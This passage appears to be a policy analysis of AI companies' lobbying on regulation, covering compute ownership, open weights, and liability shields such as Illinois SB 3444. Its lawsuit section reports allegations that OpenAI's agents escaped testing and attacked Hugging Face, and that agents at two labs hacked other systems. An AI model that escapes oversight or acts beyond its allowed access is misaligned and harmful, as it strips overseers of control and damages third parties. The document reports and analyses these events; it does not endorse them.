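A company that wanted regulation to catch more small rivals would leave the thresholds alone or ask for lower ones, but Anthropic's Framework adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation. It also calls for an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. But its compute threshold is ten times lower than the states', and it suggests that a test of a model's abilities may one day make more sense than a test of training cost. Both features could bring in an efficient mid-sized competitor. They could equally bring in a dangerous model that was cheap to make, which is the reason the Framework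 gives.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives protects small firms more strongly. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and it would have to decide at least every two years whether to raise them. OpenAI endorsed a bill containing this rule, which is some evidence against the idea that it was waiting for the rules to cover more companies. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

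Laboratories exempt from review could also lose customers. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the federal review scheme will push buyers towards closed models that look "government-approved". A bank may prefer a model that federal experts have examined to one they have not, even if the second is safer. Developers of open-weight models weren't sure they could submit theirs at all.

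Government action against a leading AI developer can also help its smaller competitors. After the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Cohere reported "huge" interest from new customers (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). This is Cohere's own account, and interest doesn't always lead to sales. Official review could help large companies in ordinary times but hurt them when officials block a model.

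The third route is through standards. Covered developers in California must describe how their plans take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry's largest members have done most to create that consensus. They also shape the details of bills. In Illinois, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5, late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could audit, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. A company that crosses the size threshold in 2030 will have to follow a system that others designed around their own way of working, although these changes look harmless and small companies are exempt.

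### Cohere's cartel charge

Cohere, a smaller developer, objected on 13 September 2026, soon after Amodei proposed that developers agree on limits to the pace of progress. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote that a few Silicon Valley companies were asking to bend competition rules and set the terms for everyone else, which he called "a cartel by any other name". He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them.

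Gomez drew on two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital, so it recognized three rating firms, without publishing how others could qualify. The firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognized firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. The second precedent was a 1985 European exemption from competition law. Carmakers had argued that manufacturers should control who could sell and service cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

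Credit rating agencies offer a good warning about AI evaluators. A developer that pays its own evaluator has the same influence over it that a bond issuer had over a rating firm, and the weak controls on evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft invited this problem. The precedent is much weaker evidence of a barrier protecting AI developers from competition, because the 1975 barrier protected the raters and did little for the companies they rated. The FRONTIER Act also differs from that precedent by requiring Commerce to publish its licensing procedure and revoke licences for specified failures.

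The car exemption is closer to what Gomez fears, because the industry used safety to obtain relief from competition law. Amodei did ask for government support where competition law hinders agreements between developers. An agreement among only the leading developers would probably leave out Cohere.

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies could form a cartel like OPEC, which limits oil production to support prices. Zuckerberg does not want to join one, and technology executives are instinctively competitive. A cartel also needs control over most of the supply. If Anthropic and OpenAI held back their models while Meta and the Chinese developers did not, customers could switch to those competitors.

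Pacing that bound only the leaders would help Cohere, as the June restrictions apparently did, so its objection is better explained by its business than by cost. In its written submission to senators, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere already set itself apart from rivals by saying it had taken no multibillion-dollar funding from a technology giant. It now sells itself as an alternative for governments and companies that don't want to depend on American suppliers. Attacking Silicon Valley's motives is good advertising for that product. The attack may also be sincere, and it isn't aimed at regulation as such. Gomez told Axios (2023) that he welcomed early government attention to AI and wanted different rules for companies that serve businesses and those that serve consumers.

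His complaint is stronger as a complaint about representation. Fortune (2026) lists Cohere and Mistral among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Neither company's home country has a vote in Springfield or Washington, but both companies would have to follow the rules made there if they grew large enough and kept their American customers.

### Who owns the computing power

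Another explanation for the split is that some companies own data centres while others rent computing capacity. An owner needs its data centres to be used to recover its investment, so it might resist any law that could leave chips idle, while a company that rents might mind less.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents, less than Google alone owned. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses slightly under half of Google's computing power, because Google also rents chips to others and needs some for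 its own products.

| Company | Where its compute comes from | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns it, and rents some out | Industry-funded regulator with voluntary audits at first |
| Microsoft | Owns it, and rents some out | Proposed licences in 2023; wants clearer rules in 2026 |
| Meta | Owns most; began renting more in late 2025 | Own directors check releases; fights state laws |
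| xAI | Owned most of what it used before SpaceX bought it | Musk backed SB 1047; the company sues over other state laws |
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Licences in 2023, no new duties in 2025, FRONTIER Act in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google | Disclosure laws in 2025, blocking power in 2026 |

Meta and Anthropic fit the theory well, and Google fits it loosely. Microsoft contradicts it by asking for licences while owning an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI changed its mind twice while renting nearly all its compute, so ownership doesn't explain the changes.

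The theory fits better if it also considers whether a company can rent out its chips. Epoch AI notes that Meta is the only one of the five large compute owners that isn't a major cloud company. If a law delayed one of Google's models, Google could rent its spare chips to another company, perhaps Anthropic. Meta would find that harder. Suppose Meta owned 2 million H100 equivalents that cost $30,000 each and lasted five years. They would lose $1 billion of value every month, used or not. Meta therefore has more reason than Google to fear what Zuckerberg called "even a month" of delay. But a delay would waste that value only if the rule stopped work on the model as well as its release, and few bills would do that.

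A cap on the pace of development would change companies' relative positions more than a disclosure law would. The company with the most chips gains most from being free to use them, so a cap would hurt Google more than a developer that rents its computing power. Anthropic rents, so Amodei's proposal for a cap is consistent with a wish to handicap a better-equipped rival. However, Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it would recover part of what it lost. Anthropic was also arguably ahead despite having less compute than Google, in which case the cap would restrain Anthropic as well.

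Six companies are too few to settle whether owning compute explains a company's position on binding rules, and the owners differ from the renters in other ways. Google, Microsoft and Meta own their compute because they were rich before the current AI boom, and they also have older businesses, more regulators to worry about and less to gain from a reputation for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI may not remain pure renters. Nolan reports that Anthropic is hiring a team to design chips and that in June 2026 OpenAI unveiled a chip it made with Broadcom.

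### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed more extensive regulation than any of its rivals had in writing. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarize it, a new regulator would license both powerful models before deployment and the data centres used to train them. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, and developers would give advance notice of large training runs. Operators of critical infrastructure would need "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving system.

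There is a sound safety argument for regulating data centres instead of models, because large data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, while a model is a file that is easy to hide. A regulator that wanted to know about dangerous training runs could learn most of what it needed from a few dozen data centre owners.

Microsoft was one of the companies renting out computing power, and under Stigler's theory we would expect an established firm to request licensing for data centers. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year for each site in security, inspections and staff. A site that earns $5 billion a year would lose 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a small cloud company's site that earns $50 million would lose 20 percent. A developer without a licensed site would have to rent from a company that had one. Unlike the burden of the safety plans in the state laws, this one would fall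 on Microsoft's direct competitors, and there is no sign in the summary of an exemption for small ones.

Microsoft's 2025 request for stricter enforcement of data centre certification would have had a similar effect, so competitive advantage explains Microsoft's position better than it explains any other company's here. But Microsoft did little to promote the licensing plan after 2023, and Smith's complaint in 2026 was about unclear rules. If Microsoft had expected licences to be very profitable, it would probably have pressed harder while Washington was looking for a model to copy.

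### Nvidia, Anthropic and the export of chips

Export controls divide the companies differently. Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power abroad, asked in 2025 for looser rules or more countries on the approved list. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had the most to lose. Anthropic wrote that spring about smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales".

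Each position fits how the speaker makes money. Tight export controls may even lower Anthropic's costs, since chips that can't be sold to China are available to the companies it rents computing power from.

Commercial interest alone does not easily explain why Amodei continued to call for strict controls in 2026. Nolan counts Nvidia among Anthropic's suppliers of computing power, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. But Nvidia had its own reasons to want Anthropic as a customer, so Anthropic may have risked little by offending it.

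In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting open-weight models. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that the industry's biggest names signed it, except Anthropic. Open models suit Nvidia because every company that runs one needs chips. The letter was awkward for a developer that sells access to closed models and wants governments to be able to withdraw them.

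### Duties that end at the download

Once people have downloaded copies of a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor how those copies are used, tighten their safeguards or shut them down. Whether this makes a duty impossible to meet depends on how the duty is worded.

- Publishing a safety plan or a model report is equally easy for both kinds of developer.
- Protecting weights from theft is not a problem, because SB 53 covers only "unreleased" weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* used the same word in an earlier version of the bill, and the FRONTIER Act refers to "nonpublic" ones.
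- Reporting incidents is possible but less useful. A developer must report what it learns, and the maker of an open model may never learn that a stranger's copy took part in a cyberattack.
- Maintaining safeguards is hard, since users can retrain a downloaded model to remove them. An evaluator who judges the model as people will really use it should therefore rate the open version as riskier.
- Withdrawing a model is impossible. The developer can take down its own copy and nothing else.

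Disclosure laws therefore burden an open developer little more than a closed one, but powers to block a release affect them differently. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act works on a closed model at any time, but on an open model only until the first download, so an official worried about an open model would have to act before its release. The bill also treats publishing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which can require a new risk assessment and report.

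Anthropic's Framework has the same gap. In extreme cases its agency could restrict access to models already in use, and its developer duties never mention open weights. It also wants developers to monitor attempts to copy a model by training on its answers, which is pointless when anyone can download the original. Anthropic sells closed models, so these provisions fit its products better than Meta's or Mistral's. This supports the theory that companies favour rules that burden their competitors more. But someone who thought that models nobody can recall are the most dangerous kind would also write these provisions, and Amodei's wish to test models before harm occurs implies that he thinks so.

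California's SB 53 is clearer about start-ups that adapt open models than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. SB 53 covers a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so it plainly excludes a start-up that downloads such a model and adjusts it with a thousandth of that amount. The FRONTIER Act doesn't refer to what the person used, and it counts the original training run together with later adjustments. This leaves more room to argue that the start-up is a frontier developer too. The start-up would then have only the Act's lighter duties, but it might not have the information to meet them.

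The federal review scheme of August 2026 reportedly avoids these difficulties by leaving out open-weight models. As Nolan points out, this exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. It also gives developers an incentive to publish their models' weights, which is undesirable from a safety standpoint.

### What companies tell investors

Companies describe regulation differently to investors, who can sue them under American securities law over misleading statements. A firm that expected a safety law to enrich it by burdening its rivals would therefore have to be careful about telling investors that the law was a danger to its business.

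Annual reports did little to distinguish Microsoft, which had asked for a licensing regulator, from Alphabet and Meta, which had not. In July 2023, two months after proposing licences, Microsoft warned investors that problems with its AI could bring liability under the European Union's proposed AI law. Alphabet, Google's parent, used much the same language about that law in its report for 2023. Meta's report for the same year said that changes in the rules on AI could limit its ability to develop the technology.

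Legal caution explains the warnings about regulation better than strategy does. A company risks a lawsuit if it leaves out a danger and risks almost nothing by listing one, so every company lists regulation. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft expected its own proposal to hurt its business. They would be informative only if a company named a particular clause, such as a size threshold or a suspension power, and said what it expected to lose.

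## Exposure to lawsuits and the demand for legal protection

A court can make an AI developer pay for harm even where no legislature has passed an AI law, so companies have good reason to warn investors about liability. A developer facing many lawsuits might welcome a safety statute that also limited what it could owe. If lawsuits explain companies' positions on regulation, the most exposed companies should push hardest for legal protection, and should start when the suits arrive.

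### Claims that need no AI statute

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence by showing that the developer owed a duty to be careful, broke that duty and so caused the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the state's general rule as making people and companies responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care as well as for deliberate acts. The committee was analysing a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused the harm autonomously. Without such a law, a developer could try to blame its AI agents when they did something nobody asked for.

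Under product liability law, an injured person can hold a company liable without showing that it was careless if its product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning. But judges developed these rules for physical goods, so the injured person may first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and not a service.

Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can enforce them. A misleading promise about safety may be enough.

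The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes all three kinds of claim, accusing OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) begins with negligent entrustment, the theory that can make someone who lends a car to a drunk friend liable for the crash. Both complaints name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company, so he has a personal interest in the rules too.

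### What a statute can change

A statute can give injured people new claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would set rules for product liability suits against AI developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. Claimants would probably no longer have to argue that software is a product.

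A statute can also affect what counts as reasonable care. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence. Obeying one helps a defendant but rarely settles the case. Under California's SB 53, developers write their own safety plans. Private claimants can't enforce the law, but someone suing for negligence could cite a company's plan as its own account of reasonable care. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little, Fortune (2026) reported.

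A safe harbour reduces liability, and its strength depends on its legal form. Immunity ends a covered claim. An affirmative defence lets the claim go ahead and makes the company prove it met the conditions. With a presumption, the court assumes the company was careful unless the claimant proves otherwise.

### When an audit is worth accepting

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that its models will cause a disaster for which courts would award $5 billion. Its expected damages are $50 million a year. A state then offers to make it liable only when it was reckless, provided it pays $20 million a year for audits and outside assessments. If the developer expects to have been reckless in one disaster out of ten, its expected damages fall to $5 million a year, and it saves $25 million a year after paying for the audits and assessments.

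| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected damages without the bargain | Expected damages with it | Cost of audits | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10 million | $1 million | $20 million | –$11 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $5 million | $20 million | +$25 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | +$70 million |

The developer breaks even at a chance of about 0.44 percent. The bargain therefore appeals most to companies that think their own models are dangerous, and accepting it does not show that a company is safe.

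Legal protection also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and lowers the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. Without protection, the developer would buy it because it saves $20 million in expected damages, but with protection it saves only $2 million, so the developer would skip it unless the auditor required it. Whether the public gains from the bargain depends on how demanding the audit is.

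An audit can also hurt the company, because if the developer ignores a fault the auditor finds, the report becomes evidence of recklessness. If this evidence raised the share of disasters in which the developer counted as reckless from one in ten to six in ten, its expected damages would be $30 million and the whole gain would disappear.

Rich companies should value protection from very large claims the most, since poorer ones would go bankrupt before paying in full. If a disaster causing $100 billion in claims had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, protection would be worth an average of $100 million a year to a company that could pay the full amount. It would be worth only $1 million a year to a start-up with $1 billion in assets.

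### Liability clauses before Illinois

Lawmakers and companies first fought over liability in California, where SB 1047's most controversial provision was liability for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Anthropic preferred penalties after harm to standards enforced beforehand, an approach that would have relied more on liability.

In March 2025, OpenAI offered the White House voluntary testing in return for "liability protections including preemption". The word "including" suggests that the company had other protections in mind too. But Chris Lehane, explaining the offer to Bloomberg in an interview carried by Insurance Journal, said that companies that cooperated should not "have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI was probably asking for relief from state regulators, and it's doubtful that the request extended to suits by injured people.

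The same submission contained a much clearer request for legal protection. OpenAI and other developers were facing numerous copyright suits over their training data, and OpenAI asked the government to protect fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. It warned that without fair use access to training data, the race with China would be "effectively over". Meta made a similar request. As the explanation predicts, the companies sought protection from lawsuits they already faced.

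California's SB 813 proposed a bargain like the one in the example. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system if a private body designated by the state's Attorney General had certified it. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield" but described it as an affirmative defence, which is weaker than immunity. Certification would be voluntary, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said developers that fell short could lose it. The plan closely resembled Dean Ball's proposal for private governance.

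The bill changed a great deal before it became law. The version the Senate passed in January 2026 created a state commission of industry experts, academics and officials to designate verification organizations, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. OpenAI endorsed the version Newsom signed in September, which CIO Dive describes as a scheme for outside verification, so the endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted the original legal shield.

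### The rival Illinois bills

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some very large harms. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

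Fernandez was right about the shield but exaggerated how much it covered. The shield in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied only to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A family could still have sued over a chatbot's advice to one teenager.

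For harms in that category, a developer would not be liable unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety plan, followed the plan before releasing the model and published a report at release. Suppose a developer met these conditions but was careless, and its agent shut down a hospital's equipment on its own and killed 99 patients. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, the developer would owe $495 million. If 100 patients died, it would owe nothing, because the harm would then fall into the protected category.

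Under the bill, a developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify for the shield by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements or by having a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Compliance with another state's similar law also counted. OpenAI had signed the EU code, worked with federal testers and had to obey SB 53 anyway, so it could have qualified with almost no new work. Anthropic could have too, which makes its opposition more significant.

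Law professors objected to the low standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law usually holds companies liable for harm from highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because companies would get near-total protection in return for very little. Congress has also limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957, but it requires them to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a major accident. SB 3444 had no similar requirements for AI companies.

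OpenAI backed away from the safe harbour within weeks. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in mid-May, Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support it. She wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped to align state and national standards, and that the company had been "silent" on liability. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published her testimony and noted that the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

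Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to accept, because without the shield the bill had almost no content left to support. SB 3444 made publishing a safety plan a condition of protection but did not require any developer to publish one. An OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

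Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, would have increased developers' liability. According to Munis, it would have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. This clause would have exposed Anthropic to less liability than OpenAI, because Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude, while ChatGPT has teenage users and several lawsuits concern them. Anthropic's support for the bill could reflect concern for children, a wish to burden a competitor, or both.

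SB 3261 became SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Transformer described the later bill as focused on catastrophic risks, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it contains no private right of action. Only state officials can enforce it, so an injured child's family could not sue under it. By endorsing the bill, OpenAI gave up its legal shield and Anthropic accepted that limit on lawsuits.

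### Anthropic's rule against immunity

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 Framework that complying with a federal law should not by itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also asked Congress not to preempt common-law claims such as negligence, which come from court decisions rather than statutes.

Anthropic has been more consistent on liability than on most other questions, from its requests on SB 1047 in 2024 to Amodei's November essay. Even its leaked federal draft reportedly left state liability law alone, though it limited state courts' power to suspend a model. Anthropic seems more willing to pay damages after a model causes harm than to let a state judge suspend the model beforehand.

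Anthropic's position also makes commercial sense, because liability costs a careful company less than a careless one. If Anthropic thinks its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster and a rival's have a 2 percent chance, ordinary liability has an expected cost of $50 million a year for Anthropic and $100 million for the rival. A liability shield would remove that advantage. The argument works only if Anthropic is right about its own safety, and most companies in other industries would rather not bet on their own carefulness.

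### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has faced a growing number of claims from users and their families. In November 2025 two groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, alleging that the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In April 2026 Florida's attorney general said he would subpoena the company over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. He also opened a criminal investigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

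In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

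California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the heading of *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which legislators did not write for AI. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. The state can ask a judge to order the company to stop, so ordinary law already gives courts some power to restrain a developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants such an order, along with penalties and the profits from the practices he calls risky.

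The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

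In its complaint, the state points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps to prove that the company could have foreseen one. The state also calls OpenAI's assurances about secure testing misleading. It would have less evidence if OpenAI had warned and promised less. If the suit succeeds, voluntary commitments will carry more legal risk than they seemed to, and a statute that specified exactly what to disclose might look safer.

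### How well the lawsuits fit the positions

The timing counts against the idea that lawsuits drove OpenAI to seek protection through safety laws. OpenAI made its offer to the White House eight months before the seven chatbot suits. It backed SB 3444 in the same month as the Florida subpoena, but it renounced the legal shield in May, before the states sued. In September, when it faced more claims than ever, it endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which leaves state consumer protection and child safety laws in place.

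The protection OpenAI backed doesn't match its lawsuits either. SB 3444 would not have helped in any of the chatbot cases, because none involved a weapon of mass destruction or an AI that committed a crime by itself against 100 people. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack only if the damage had reached $1 billion. The bill makes more sense as protection from liability for a disaster that hasn't happened. A company that believed such disasters were possible had more reason to want that protection than one that didn't. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore compatible with sincere fear of AI, but not with a willingness to pay for the damage AI causes.

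OpenAI accepted the Illinois audits before the break-in, so the only legal troubles that could have prompted its decision were those over chatbots. Even without a safe harbour, a company can use a good audit report to show that it was careful. But the Illinois audits check plans for catastrophic risk and don't begin until 2028, so they would be of little use in a case about what ChatGPT told a distressed user.

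Lawsuits may instead have made it harder for AI companies to ask for legal protection. A company accused of contributing to its customers' deaths can't easily campaign for immunity, and Illinois's proposed liability shield, SB 3444, drew immediate outrage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time".

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the explanation further. They sell models of similar ability, so a catastrophe could expose both to similar claims. Both have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Yet in April they took opposite sides on who should pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic may have risked little by opposing the shield,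 since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, but it repeated the position in its Framework two months later, when it had no rival's bill to oppose.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in their exposure to lawsuits involving chatbot users, and on this issue their positions do follow their interests. Anthropic backed liability for harm to children, which was more likely to affect OpenAI.

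The explanation fits other developers to varying degrees. In 2025, Google asked that developers not be held liable for customers' misuse, a protection that would cover everyday harms as well as disasters. By endorsing SB 1047, Elon Musk was probably accepting liability for his own company. Meta and Microsoft have taken no known position on the Illinois liability shield.

### Whether open release shifts liability

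A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used, but may also reduce its legal exposure. That exposure depends largely on what the developer knew. In a California suit from April 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI could have known because the conversations took place on its own service. If the man had run an open model on his own computer, its developer could not have read his conversations or cut off his access.

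Under the Illinois design bill, a company that deploys an AI system would be liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" to the system. It would also be liable if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product against the terms of the warranty. A start-up that downloaded a model and removed its safeguards would probably be liable.

Adding a defendant doesn't necessarily free the original developer from liability. People who strip the safeguards from a downloaded model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so an injured person will still prefer to sue a company like Meta. They could argue that the removal of the safeguards was foreseeable, and that publishing a model nobody can recall was itself careless. That argument is stronger for more dangerous models.

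SB 3444 would have favoured developers of open models. A company would have had to follow its safety plan only until release, and to describe how it would monitor for harm only to the extent that it ran the model itself. A developer could have published a model's weights, stopped monitoring it and kept its protection from claims over a catastrophe. Open release would limit only part of Meta's exposure, though, because Meta also runs chatbots for its own users and can be sued over those just as OpenAI can.
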